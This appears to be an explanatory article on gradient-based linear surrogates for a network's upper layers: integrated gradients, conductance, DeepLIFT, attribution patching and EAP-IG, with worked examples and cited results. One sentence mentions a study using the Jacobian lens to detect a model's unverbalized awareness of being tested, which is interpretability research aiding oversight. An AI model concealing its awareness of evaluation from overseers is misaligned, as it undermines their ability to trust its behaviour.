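# Linear approximations of a neural network's upper layers from gradients and baselines

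## Replacing the upper layers of a network with a linear function

A linear approximation of a neural network's upper layers replaces everything the network computes above a chosen layer with a weighted sum. Researchers use these sums to study how trained networks reach their outputs, because each term's contribution to the total is explicit, whereas the real upper layers mix their inputs in ways that nobody can read off directly. The weights come from gradients, which a computer can obtain for every unit of a layer at once. Because the upper layers are not linear, the approximation can be badly wrong, and the size of the error depends on a few choices that are easy to overlook.

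### Layers, activations and gradients

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using parameters set during training, and passes a new list to the layer above. Most networks also apply a simple nonlinear function. A common one is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The numbers passed between layers are called activations, and each position in the list is called a unit. An image classifier takes pixel values and computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. A final step converts the logits into probabilities. A language model takes text, and its logits score every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Most current language models are transformers, which keep a vector at each token position, called the residual stream, that every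 layer reads from and adds to.

A forward pass runs the network from input to output. The derivative of the score with respect to an activation is the rate at which the score changes when that activation changes very slightly from its value in the forward pass and the others in its layer stay fixed. The gradient is the list of these derivatives for a whole layer, and one backward pass computes all of them. When several outputs matter, each has its own gradient, and the Jacobian is the matrix with these gradients as its rows. Derivatives describe tiny changes around the current activations and may not predict the effect of larger changes.

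### The linear surrogate

In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) wrote a network as f = g∘h and called the pair (g, h) a slice. The lower part, h, computes activations from the input, and the upper part, g, turns them into a single number, which is often a logit but can be any differentiable score. For instance, to find out why a classifier chose "sports car" over "convertible", they used the difference between the two class scores.

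The upper layers can be written as a function g of one layer's activations alone only if all the information that reaches the output passes through that layer. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision transformer where this condition fails. Removing an entire attention layer or an entire MLP layer (the block of ordinary units that follows attention) reduced performance by only about 10%, because the residual stream carried the earlier information past the removed layer. The activations of such a layer can still be studied, but g then has to include the rest of the residual stream, held fixed.

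The linear surrogate for g is

ĝ(h) = g(b) + w·(h − b) = g(b) + w₁(h₁ − b₁) + w₂(h₂ − b₂) + …

Here b is the baseline, a set of reference activations from which differences are measured. It may be all zeros or the activations produced by a reference input. The constant g(b) is the baseline output. The coefficients w are the attribution weights, one per activation, and each product wᵢ(hᵢ − bᵢ) is the contribution of unit i. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) describes several well-known explanation methods as a baseline prediction plus a sum of contributions. It also notes that some of them linearise only the part of the network above an intermediate layer. These include Grad-CAM, which draws heat maps from a convolutional layer, and TCAV, which tests how strongly a class score depends on a concept such as stripes.

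### Where the line touches and where its slope comes from

A small upper network with two units is enough to show most of what can happen:

g(h₁, h₂) = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1) + h₁·h₂

The actual activations are h = (2, 1) and the baseline is b = (0, 0). At h the ReLU term is 2 and the product is 2, so g(h) = 4. At b the input to the ReLU is −1 and the product is zero, so g(b) = 0. Large networks also have thresholds in their activation functions and products in attention, where one computed quantity multiplies another.

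At h, the ReLU is above its threshold and has slope 1 with respect to each unit. The product adds h₂ = 1 to the slope for the first unit and h₁ = 2 to the slope for the second, so the gradient at h is (2, 3).

A first-order Taylor approximation, the usual way to linearise a function, matches the function's value and slope at a single point. A linear surrogate for g can use two different points. It equals g at the anchor by construction, and it takes its slope from the gradient of g at the slope point. For example, Melander and colleagues define one of their contribution scores as the difference from baseline times the gradient at the actual input. The corresponding surrogate has its anchor at the baseline b and its slope point at the actual input h. The table gives the values of three surrogates for the example.

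| Activations | True g | Anchor b, slope from h | Anchor h, slope from h | Anchor b, slope from b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

Moving the anchor from b to h lowers every prediction by 3 but leaves the differences between predictions unchanged, so the choice of anchor matters only if the surrogate has to reproduce the score itself. Moving the slope point to b does more damage, because the ReLU is off there and both factors of the product are zero, so the gradient is (0, 0) and the surrogate is flat. The slope can also come from more than one point. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) average the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input, which makes the contributions add up exactly to g(h) − g(b), a property they call completeness.

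### What the surrogate is for

One use of the linear approximation is to divide a prediction among hidden units. The gradient is needed for this because a strongly active unit may lower the score or have no effect on it. Leino and colleagues compared choosing units by gradient with choosing them by activation in VGG16, an image classifier. For a given class, they kept a small set of units in one layer, set the rest to zero, and measured how many images of the class the reduced network still identified. When they chose units by their average gradient over images of the class, as few as 1% of the units could match the full network, compared with at least half when they chose by average activation. For the class "chainsaw", the full network identified 14% of the images, the best gradient-chosen subset 71%, and the best activation-chosen subset 21%, all without false positives. This is evidence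 only for the attribution weights, because the ranking did not multiply them by any difference from a baseline.

Melander and colleagues computed the full contribution of every channel (one feature detector applied across the whole image) to the top logit in the classifier ResNet-50 for 50,000 images, then looked for groups of channels that tended to contribute together. In one case, removing the 2% of channels most prominent in the groups linked to "black widow" sharply reduced accuracy on that class and left accuracy on other classes largely intact. Because contributions are only estimates, removing channels in this way is a good test of them.

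The surrogate also helps people read what a network has computed partway through. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) replace all the layers above a chosen point with one matrix. This matrix is the Jacobian of the final residual stream with respect to the intermediate one, averaged over token positions and a thousand prompts. The model's own output step turns the result into scores over the vocabulary. They call this method the Jacobian lens. In this report's terms, it has a baseline of zero and no constant term. When they asked a model to count to five and introspect, the high-scoring tokens at intermediate layers included "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses the same lens and tests whether the probability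 on selected groups of tokens can reveal a model's awareness of being tested when its output does not mention it.

A third use of linear estimates is to screen components before running experiments that take a lot of compute. This use allows the most direct comparison between the estimates and measured effects.

### Activation patching and attribution patching

Activation patching replaces an activation with another value, reruns the upper network and records how much the score changes. The replacement usually comes from a second input that differs from the first in one respect. Neel Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which should continue with "Mary". In the corrupted version Mary gives the bag, so the right continuation is "John". The score is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Copying one activation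 from the original, clean run into the corrupted run and measuring how far the score moves back towards "Mary" shows whether that activation carries the information about who gave the bag.

Each such measurement needs its own forward pass. Attribution patching estimates the result instead, as the gradient times the change in activation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, put the two side by side. With M for the score as a function of the activation a, and δ for the change,

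measured effect: M(a + δ) − M(a)

linear estimate: ∇M(a)·δ

Two forward passes give all the differences and one backward pass gives all the gradients, however many components there are. Nanda compares the compute required for GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1,200 attention heads (the parts that move information between token positions). Patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. The linear estimate takes about as much compute as four forward passes, since a backward pass takes roughly as much as two, so patching needs about 30,000 times as much compute. Nanda recommends using the estimate to generate hypotheses, then testing the top-ranked components with activation patching. False alarms do little harm because this follow-up will expose them, but a component that the estimate misses may never be tested.

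Sources differ on where to take the gradient. Nanda patches clean activations into the corrupted run and takes the gradient at the corrupted run. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) starts from the clean run and takes the gradient there. In the two-unit example, with b as the corrupted run and h as the clean one, Nanda's convention gives an estimate of zero for every patch, while the opposite convention gives 4 and 3.

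The measured effects also depend on the direction of patching. Suppose an output needs both A and B. Removing either from the clean run destroys the output, while restoring either to the corrupted run does nothing. If A or B alone is enough, removing either does nothing, while restoring either recovers the output. Activation patching is the standard for judging attribution patching because it measures the true effect of a particular intervention, but a different intervention on the same unit can have a different true effect.

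The accuracy of the estimates has to be checked against measurements for each model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares the two in models that turn camera images and verbal instructions into robot movements. In one of these models, π0.5, the correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.089, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Of all the types of altered instruction, the type that changed a direction had the largest positive estimated effect, but its measured effect was negative.

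### One change at a time, and all changes together

In the two-unit example, attribution patching from h is exact for single units. Setting h₁ to zero lowers the score from 4 to g(0, 1) = 0, a fall of 4, and the gradient estimate is 2 × 2 = 4. Setting h₂ to zero lowers it to g(2, 0) = 1, a fall of 3, and the gradient estimate is 3 × 1 = 3. The estimates match because the product is linear in each unit when the other is fixed, and the ReLU's input never falls below its threshold.

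Setting both units to zero lowers the score from 4 to 0, but the gradient-based estimate is a drop of 7. The product causes 2 of the extra 3, because it contributes 2 to the score and the estimate counts that contribution once for each unit. The ReLU causes the other 1. Its input drops from 2 to −1, so the estimate for its output is a drop of 3, but the output drops by only 2 because it cannot go below zero.

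Exact measurements have the same problem as the gradient. Activation patching from h also gives 4 and 3, which sum to 7. Patching in the other direction, from b, gives 1 for restoring h₁ and 0 for restoring h₂, which sum to 1. All four numbers are correct, but neither sum equals the total difference of 4. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) shows this algebraically for a small system that contains a product. The joint effect of two interventions includes a term that multiplies one by the other, which a first-order approximation leaves out.

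The sum of the separate effects can also be wrong in real models, and it can understate the joint effect instead of overstating it as in the toy example. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) reports an experiment on GPT-2 small, in a task where the model has to complete a span of years with a later year. Replacing the output of one early MLP layer with its average lowered the score by 0.374, and doing this to the next MLP layer lowered it by 0.517. Doing it to both lowered the score by 1.107, more than the 0.891 total of the separate effects. The two layers partly overlap in function, so each matters more once the other's output is replaced.

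Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) generalized this in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*. A method satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set of n features, the sum of their contributions equals the change in output from removing the whole set. In the example, the gradient at h satisfies Sensitivity-1 but fails Sensitivity-2. Completeness is the case where n is the total number of features. The methods they compared include gradient times input, integrated gradients and removing one feature at a time. They proved that these methods satisfy the condition for every n only if the model behaves linearly, because a single number per feature cannot represent interactions between features.

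In an experiment on handwritten digits, pixels were deleted in order of importance according to two rankings, one from single-pixel removal and one from integrated gradients. The single-pixel ranking changed the score faster at first, but the integrated gradients ranking had overtaken it after about 20 pixels. Neither ranking is better in general, since they measure different things.

Accuracy for single changes and accuracy for the whole difference therefore need separate tests. Searching for individual attention heads to patch requires accuracy for single changes, and in the example the gradient at h is ideal for this. Dividing a prediction among all the units of a layer requires accuracy for the whole difference, where the same gradient is off by 75%. Testing a circuit, a set of components thought to produce a behaviour together, falls between these cases because it involves changing many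 components at once but not all of them. Zhang, Zheng and Wang, whose method improves the estimates for single components, warn that low error on those estimates does not guarantee that a jointly patched circuit is faithful to the model.

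## Choosing the weights: the gradient at one point or averaged along a path

In the two-unit example, the gradient at h exactly predicts the effect of changing either unit alone but overstates the effect of changing both together by 75%. No weights can be exact in both cases, because the individual effects of 4 and 3 add up to 7, while the total change is 4. Before choosing the weights, a researcher therefore has to decide whether the surrogate should match the individual effects or the total change.

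### Four sets of weights for one function

The common options all take the gradient of g somewhere on the way from the baseline b to the actual activations h. The point gradient at h needs one backward pass per input. The gradient at b is cheaper still, because one backward pass serves every input that shares the baseline. The gradient at the midpoint needs an extra forward pass through the upper network, starting from activations halfway between b and h. The path-averaged gradient uses the whole line between them:

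wᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂hᵢ(b + α(h − b)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, all the activations move in a straight line from b to h. Multiplying wᵢ by hᵢ − bᵢ gives the integrated gradient of unit i. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* defines it for input features such as pixels, but the formula works just as well for activations. The table shows the result of each option for the example, where the true change is 4.

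| Weights | Formula | w₁, w₂ | Contributions | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at h | ∇g(h) | 2, 3 | 4, 3 | 7 |
| Gradient at the baseline | ∇g(b) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Gradient at the midpoint | ∇g(b + ½(h − b)) | 3/2, 2 | 3, 2 | 5 |
| Average along the path | ∫₀¹ ∇g(b + α(h − b)) dα | 7/6, 5/3 | 7/3, 5/3 | 4 |

The last row averages the gradient along the line, where the activations are (2α, α). The ReLU's input there is 3α − 1, so the ReLU is on for the last two-thirds of the path and its average slope is 2/3. The product adds h₂ to the slope for the first unit and h₁ to the slope for the second. Along the path, h₂ averages 1/2 and h₁ averages 1, so the weights are 2/3 + 1/2 = 7/6 and 2/3 + 1 = 5/3.

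The midpoint gradient is exact for the product, and its whole error of 1 comes from the ReLU. The ReLU is already active at the midpoint, so the estimate uses a slope of 1 for the whole path, including the first third, where the true slope is zero.

### Why the path average adds up

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Write φ(α) = g(b + α(h − b)) for the score at each point of the line, so that φ(0) = g(b) and φ(1) = g(h). The chain rule gives the rate at which the score changes along the line:

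φ′(α) = Σᵢ (hᵢ − bᵢ) · ∂g/∂hᵢ(b + α(h − b))

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives the total change on the left. On the right, each difference hᵢ − bᵢ is constant and moves outside its integral, which leaves the path-averaged weight:

g(h) − g(b) = Σᵢ (hᵢ − bᵢ) · wᵢ

The proof requires g to be continuous and to have a derivative almost everywhere. According to *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, networks of ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling operations meet this condition. The paper's motivating example is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2. The output rises from 0 to 1, but the function saturates and is flat beyond x = 1, so the gradient at the input is zero and gives the feature an attribution of zero. The average gradient along the path is 1/2, because the slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second. Multiplying this average by the difference between the input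 and the baseline, which is 2, gives the correct change in output of 1.

Completeness guarantees that the surrogate matches g only at the two ends of the path. The surrogate with weights 7/6 and 5/3 is exact at (0, 0) and (2, 1), but halfway between them it predicts 2, where g is 1. At (2, 0) it predicts 7/3 instead of 1, and at (0, 1) it predicts 5/3 instead of 0.

The weights are also specific to one input. For activations of (1, 1), the path-averaged weights are 1 and 1, which correctly predict g(1, 1) = 2, whereas the weights from (2, 1) would predict about 2.8. Each input therefore needs its own surrogate, which reproduces a score the forward pass already computed. The surrogate adds a division of that score among the units, but completeness alone cannot show that the division is right, because infinitely many pairs of numbers add up to 4.

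The contributions of 7/3 and 5/3 do not match the effects of changing one unit at a time, whether starting from h (4 and 3) or from b (1 and 0). Ancona and colleagues show that the effect of removing one feature equals the change in that feature times the average gradient along a path where only that feature changes. Activation patching and integrated gradients therefore average the same derivative over different points.

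Any other path from b to h also gives contributions that add up to 4. If h₁ moves first, h₁ contributes 1 and h₂ contributes 3. If h₂ moves first, h₁ contributes 4 and h₂ contributes 0. Averaging the two orders gives 2.5 for h₁ and 1.5 for h₂, which economists call their Shapley values. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* defends the straight line by proving that it is the only single path that always gives two variables equal contributions when swapping them never changes the function and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline.

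The Shapley value also passes this test, because it averages over several paths, but it can disagree with integrated gradients. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, the variable that sets the minimum, while the Shapley value gives each variable half. The paper calls a preference between these answers somewhat subjective.

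### Two paths at a hidden layer

At a hidden layer, we must also choose the path from b to h. These two activations usually come from running the lower layers on a baseline input x′ and the actual input x. One method moves the activations in a straight line from b to h. The other blends x′ and x in varying proportions and runs the lower layers on each blend, so the activations trace a curve from b to h.

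Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, defined a contribution along this curve and named it conductance. For unit j it is

Cⱼ = ∫₀¹ (∂g/∂hⱼ) · (dhⱼ/dα) dα

with both derivatives taken at the blended input x′ + α(x − x′). The second factor is the speed at which the unit moves, so the gradient counts most where the activation is changing fastest. The conductances of a layer also add up to g(h) − g(b), by the same theorem.

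The choice of path can reverse the ranking of units. Suppose the lower layer of the example takes one number x and computes h₁ = ReLU(2x) and h₂ = ReLU(2x − 1). As x goes from 0 to 1, the activations go from (0, 0) to (2, 1), as before. In the first half, only h₁ rises and g stays at zero. In the second half, both units rise by 1 and g rises to 4. The conductances are 3/2 for h₁ and 5/2 for h₂, whereas the straight line gives 7/3 and 5/3. The upper network, the baseline and the final activations are the same in both calculations.

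One argument for the curve is that the network can reach every point on it. In this example, no x produces the activations (1, 1/2) at the midpoint of the straight line. But the blended inputs, such as a photograph at half brightness, may still be unlike anything in the training data, so the curve only reduces the problem.

Conductance also does not always fit the form of a linear surrogate. Dividing Cⱼ by hⱼ − bⱼ gives each unit's weight, 3/4 and 5/2 in this example. But if a unit rises along the curve and then falls back to its baseline value, hⱼ − bⱼ is zero while its conductance can be nonzero, and then no weight can reproduce the conductance.

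Melander and colleagues describe both paths. They credit the curved one to work on retina models by Tanaka and colleagues in 2019, although its formula is the same as conductance's. They value the curved path because it lets them further divide each hidden unit's contribution among the input pixels. Dhamdhere and colleagues had limited their main comparison to 100 images because their implementation scaled badly. Melander and colleagues use less computation by recording how much each unit's activation changes between one blended input and the next and multiplying that change by the gradient. This takes one backward pass per step for the whole layer.

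### Internal influence

Leino and colleagues define internal influence as the average of ∂g/∂hⱼ over a chosen distribution of inputs. If the distribution is a single input, the result is the gradient at that point. If it is a whole class of images, the weights describe the class. If it is uniform over the blends between a baseline and an input, the result resembles integrated gradients but omits the rate at which each unit's activation changes along the path from baseline to input.

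In the example, the average gradients over the blended inputs are 3/4 and 3/2. Multiplied by the differences of 2 and 1, they give contributions of 3/2 and 3/2, which add up to 3 instead of 4. The shortfall comes from the second unit, which changes only in the second half of the path, where its gradient is large. The plain average gives equal weight to the first half, where its gradient is small.

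Dhamdhere and colleagues object that internal influence can have the wrong sign. Their example is a unit with activation −x that passes its value straight to the output. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output falls by 1, but the internal influence is +1. The objection holds if internal influence is read as the unit's contribution. As an attribution weight, +1 is correct, because multiplying it by the unit's change of −1 gives the output's change of −1.

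They also compared the measures on Inception, an image classifier. For each measure, they took the ten highest-scoring channels in each of 100 images, removed each channel separately, and recorded the fall in the logit of the predicted label. The correlation between score and measured fall was 0.92 for activation times the point gradient, 0.79 for conductance, 0.49 for internal influence and 0.07 for the activation alone. They treat the highest correlation as an artefact, because removing one channel at a time is much like computing a gradient, but it is an advantage for anyone who wants to predict the effect of single removals.

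Conductance did well in a test that removed several channels together. On average, removing 3.7 high-conductance channels changed an image's predicted label, and no image needed more than 16 removed. Removing the ten channels with the highest internal influence changed the label for only 5 of the 100 images. The test did not include activation times gradient, the closest alternative.

They also trained small classifiers on the channels that each method selected, using four sets of five labels. With five channels, average accuracy was 69% for conductance, 57% for activation times gradient and 49% for internal influence. With twenty channels, it was 88% for conductance and 84% for activation times gradient, a small gap for tests with about 20 images per label.

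### When cheaper rules are good enough

Melander and colleagues work out which assumptions reduce the curved-path formula to rules that need only one gradient. If the upper network is linear along the path, ∂g/∂hⱼ is constant and can be taken outside the integral. The remaining integral is the unit's total change, hⱼ − bⱼ, so the contribution is the point gradient times hⱼ − bⱼ. This generalizes activation times gradient to baselines other than zero.

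If the lower network is also linear along the path, the unit's change equals its derivative with respect to the input times the change in the input. Using that product in place of the measured change gives a hidden-layer version of input times gradient. In the example, both units have a derivative of 2 at x = 1, so this rule gives a rise of 2 for each, although the second rises by only 1. The predicted total change is 10, compared with 7 for activation times gradient, which uses the actual changes.

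Melander and colleagues use integrated gradients to identify important channels. They then use input times gradient to map the pixels that drive those channels, because the full integral would take much more compute.

DeepLIFT, a method by Shrikumar and colleagues, takes a different shortcut. Ancona and colleagues proved that its standard "Rescale" rule amounts to an ordinary backward pass with one substitution. At each nonlinearity f, the derivative gives way to a finite-difference slope,

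(f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄)

where z is the input to f on the actual run and z̄ is its input on the baseline run. For the ReLU in the example, z = 2 and z̄ = −1, so the slope is 2/3, exactly the path average. With many layers the two no longer agree exactly, because multiplying average slopes is different from averaging their products. In the experiments of Ancona and colleagues, DeepLIFT was nevertheless close to integrated gradients on most tasks, especially with simple models, and it needed only one backward pass.

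The rule has no substitute for the derivative of a product. If the product in the example keeps its ordinary derivative at h, DeepLIFT predicts a total change of 6, because it counts the product once for each unit. Ancona and colleagues saw the same weakness in recurrent networks whose gates multiply one signal by another, where DeepLIFT diverged from integrated gradients and lost completeness. Transformers multiply signals in attention, so the caution applies to them too. (Frozen gradients avoid the double counting by treating one factor as a constant.)

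*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* also objects that finite differences do not in general obey the chain rule. Two networks that compute the same function in different ways can therefore get different DeepLIFT contributions, while their gradients and path averages are the same.

The next table collects the results for the example with its one-input lower layer. The true change is again 4.

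| Rule | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, straight line | 7/3 | 5/3 | 4 |
| Conductance | 3/2 | 5/2 | 4 |
| Internal influence times difference | 3/2 | 3/2 | 3 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 10/3 | 8/3 | 6 |
| Activation times gradient | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Input times gradient, hidden version | 4 | 6 | 10 |

### The midpoint as a one-step integral

Practical implementations approximate the path average using the gradient at a limited number of points. The simplest approximation uses only the gradient at the midpoint. For a quadratic function, this gives the exact total change because the gradient varies at a constant rate along the line, so its average equals its midpoint value.

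In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared midpoint gradients with gradients at the base point, which is the activations before patching. They mainly study interventions that copy a learned part of a language model's hidden state from one input to another. To check their theory, they measured how well each gradient predicts the effect of copying the whole state just before the output, where the exact effect is known.

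Their test sets contain most pairs of inputs in both directions. For such a pair, averaging the two base-point estimates uses the gradients at both ends of the line, which is the trapezoid rule for the integral. For a smooth function, the midpoint estimate should have about half the error of this average, with the opposite sign. Across thirteen models, the signs were opposite in 880 of the 882 cases where both errors were nonzero, and the median ratio of the midpoint error to the trapezoid error was −0.52. A weighted average with one-third of the weight on the base-point estimate and two-thirds on the midpoint estimate cancels the leading error. It was more accurate than either estimate alone in all but three tasks.

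This close fit was measured just before the output, where the upper network is easy to approximate because it consists of only a final normalisation step and the matrix that produces the logits. The researchers also left a fourteenth model, Gemma-2-9B, out of the main count after seeing its results, because it passes its logits through a function that flattens large values. A sharp bend can break the relation between the two errors. In the two-unit example, the average of the two end gradients predicts 3.5 and the midpoint gradient predicts 5, so the midpoint has twice the error instead of half.

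The midpoint's advantage also applies only to the whole change. If a patch changes only part of the state, the midpoint of the full line is not the midpoint of the patch's path, and second-order terms remain in the error. In the example, the midpoint weights predict that removing each unit separately from h lowers the score by 3 and 2, but the score actually falls by 4 and 3.

### How many steps the integral needs

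With m steps, the usual approximation is

wᵢ ≈ (1/m) Σₖ ∂g/∂hᵢ(b + (k/m)(h − b))

A left-hand sum takes k from 0 to m − 1, so it includes the baseline and leaves out the actual activations. A right-hand sum takes k from 1 to m. The trapezoid rule averages the two sums. With five steps in the example, the predicted total change is 3.4 with the left-hand sum, 4.8 with the right-hand sum and 4.1 with the trapezoid rule.

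*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends 20 to 300 steps, each requiring a gradient call, and suggests adding steps until the contributions roughly sum to the change in output. Melander and colleagues use ten. Computing contributions for 16 layers of ResNet-50 over 50,000 images took them 4.1 hours on one graphics card with ten steps, compared with 1.3 hours for a rule that uses a single gradient. The relative gap was wider for Gemma-3n, a language model with 5.4 billion parameters, at about 8 seconds per 128-token input compared with 0.72 seconds.

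*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents a way to measure the error of these sums. A ReLU network is linear as long as no ReLU switches on or off. The paper's algorithm finds every point on the line from baseline to input where a ReLU switches. The gradient is constant between neighbouring switches, so multiplying one gradient per segment by the segment's length and adding the results gives the exact integral.

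They applied this to three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with a black image as the baseline. For each image they first followed the standard advice and used enough steps for the sum of the contributions to nearly match the change in output. The individual contributions were still wrong by 24%, 25% and 45% on average in the three networks. Errors on different pixels can cancel in the sum, so a correct total is weak evidence that the integration has converged.

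They then counted the steps needed to stay within 5% of the exact answer, leaving out images that needed more than 1,000.

| Network | Segments in the exact method | Left-hand sum | Right-hand sum | Trapezoid rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,583 | 137 | 139 | 92 |
| Medium | 3,579 | 150 | 148 | 92 |
| Large | 14,065 | 269 | 278 | 223 |

Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend the trapezoid rule, although for some images it was worse than the simpler sums. These numbers are for pixels, which have the whole network above them. A hidden layer has fewer nonlinearities above it, so it may need fewer steps, but five or ten is still small compared with these numbers. The exact method also requires a piecewise linear network, which excludes a transformer's attention. For transformers, a reasonable substitute is to increase the number of steps until the individual contributions, not just their sum,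 stop changing.

### Integrated gradients for finding circuits

Attribution patching can also score the connections between components, which researchers call edges. An edge runs from a component u to a later component v that reads its output. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in u's output by the gradient of a loss L with respect to v's input:

EAP score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL(clean input)

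where zᵤ is u's output on the clean input and z′ᵤ its output on the corrupted one. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, replaced the single gradient with an average over blends of the two inputs, and named the result EAP-IG:

EAP-IG score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))

Here x and x′ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, the lists of numbers that represent their tokens inside the model. The method blends embeddings because words can't be blended. Averaging the gradient along the path can reveal an important edge even if the gradient is zero at the clean input, because it is usually nonzero somewhere else on the path.

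The averaging also makes more losses usable. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common loss, measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the original ones. On the clean input, this divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and EAP scores every edge at zero. Averaging over the blended inputs avoids this problem because they give nonzero gradients.

EAP-IG does not have the completeness property of integrated gradients at the hidden layers. It averages gradients evenly over blended inputs and multiplies by the total difference, which is the same as internal influence times difference. In the two-unit example, that calculation gave a total of 3 instead of 4. It assigned 3/2 to each unit, whereas patching them separately from h gives 4 and 3. EAP-IG can therefore estimate single patches less accurately than the plain gradient when saturation is not the problem.

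Hanna and colleagues judged EAP-IG by the circuits it finds. They tested it on six tasks in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges. For each task, they kept between 30 and 1,000 edges, or up to 2,000 where no smaller circuit was enough, replaced all the others with their values from the corrupted run, and checked whether the model still performed the task. Circuits from EAP-IG did as well as those from EAP or better. Circuits from exact patching of one edge at a time beat both only sometimes. This test changes thousands of edges together, so a score that is less accurate for single edges can still lead to a better circuit.

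With m = 5, the setting Hanna and colleagues chose, EAP-IG in theory takes five times as much compute as EAP, whatever the size of the model. Marks and colleagues proposed an alternative in the same year that interpolates each component's own output instead of the prompt. If only one component's output changes and the rest of the input stays clean, the exact integral equals the result of activation patching for that component, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. But this method needs separate runs for each layer, so its compute grows with the depth of the model, while EAP-IG gets the gradients for every layer from one set of blended prompts. Hanna and colleagues found that the two methods performed similarly, and EAP-IG remains in use. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), for example, uses it to locate the parts of a language model to change when editing the facts it has stored.

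## Weights from a backward pass with the nonlinear parts held fixed

Averaging gradients along a path takes several backward passes per input. In some networks, a single backward pass already gives contributions that add up to the output. In most others, treating certain nonlinear factors as constants during the backward pass is enough to achieve this. The result is called a frozen gradient.

### ReLU networks without biases

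Most layers add a constant, called a bias, to each weighted sum they compute. Take an upper network with two ReLUs and no biases:

g(h₁, h₂) = 2·ReLU(h₁ − h₂) + ReLU(h₁ + h₂)

At h = (2, 1) the inputs to the ReLUs are 1 and 3, so g(h) = 5. Both ReLUs are on, so the gradient is 2·(1, −1) + (1, 1) = (3, −1). Its dot product with h is 3·2 − 1·1 = 5, which is the whole output.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that this holds for every ReLU network without biases. Multiplying all the activations by a positive number k leaves each ReLU on or off as before, so the output is also multiplied by k:

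g(kh) = k·g(h)

Differentiating both sides with respect to k and setting k to 1 gives ∇g(h)·h = g(h). Since g(0) = 0, a linear surrogate with a zero baseline needs no constant term.

The gradient is also the same at every point on the line from zero to h, because no ReLU switches along the way, so the average gradient along the line equals the gradient at h. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) used this in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* to show that gradient times input equals integrated gradients from a zero baseline in such networks. Their proof also covers functions where multiplying the input by k multiplies the output by kⁿ. For these functions, integrated gradients equal gradient times input divided by n. The product h₁·h₂ has n = 2, which is why gradient times input counts it twice.

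To measure the effect of biases, they trained three image classifiers with and without them. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet photographs for which the correct class was among the top five guesses and the average relative difference between gradient times input and integrated gradients.

| Network | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without | Difference with biases | Difference without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
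| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The small differences in the last column come from numerical integration. The large differences beside them show that a single gradient is a poor substitute for the path average in an ordinary classifier. Removing the biases reduces accuracy only slightly, but it requires training a new network, so it doesn't help explain an existing one.

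Even weights that agree with integrated gradients can predict the wrong output when only one variable changes. In the example, the surrogate is 3h₁ − h₂. Setting h₂ to zero gives 6, which is correct, but setting h₁ to zero gives −1, while the true output is 1.

### What the biases contribute

Now add a bias of 1 to the first ReLU and −1 to the second:

g(h₁, h₂) = 2·ReLU(h₁ − h₂ + 1) + ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1)

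At (2, 1) both ReLUs receive 2, so g(h) = 6. The gradient is still (3, −1), and its product with the activations is still 5, which leaves 1 unexplained. Srinivas and Fleuret assign this remainder to the biases. Each bias contributes its value times the derivative of the output with respect to it, here 2·1 = 2 and 1·(−1) = −1. With β for the list of biases, the full decomposition is

g(h) = ∇ₕg·h + ∇ᵦg·β

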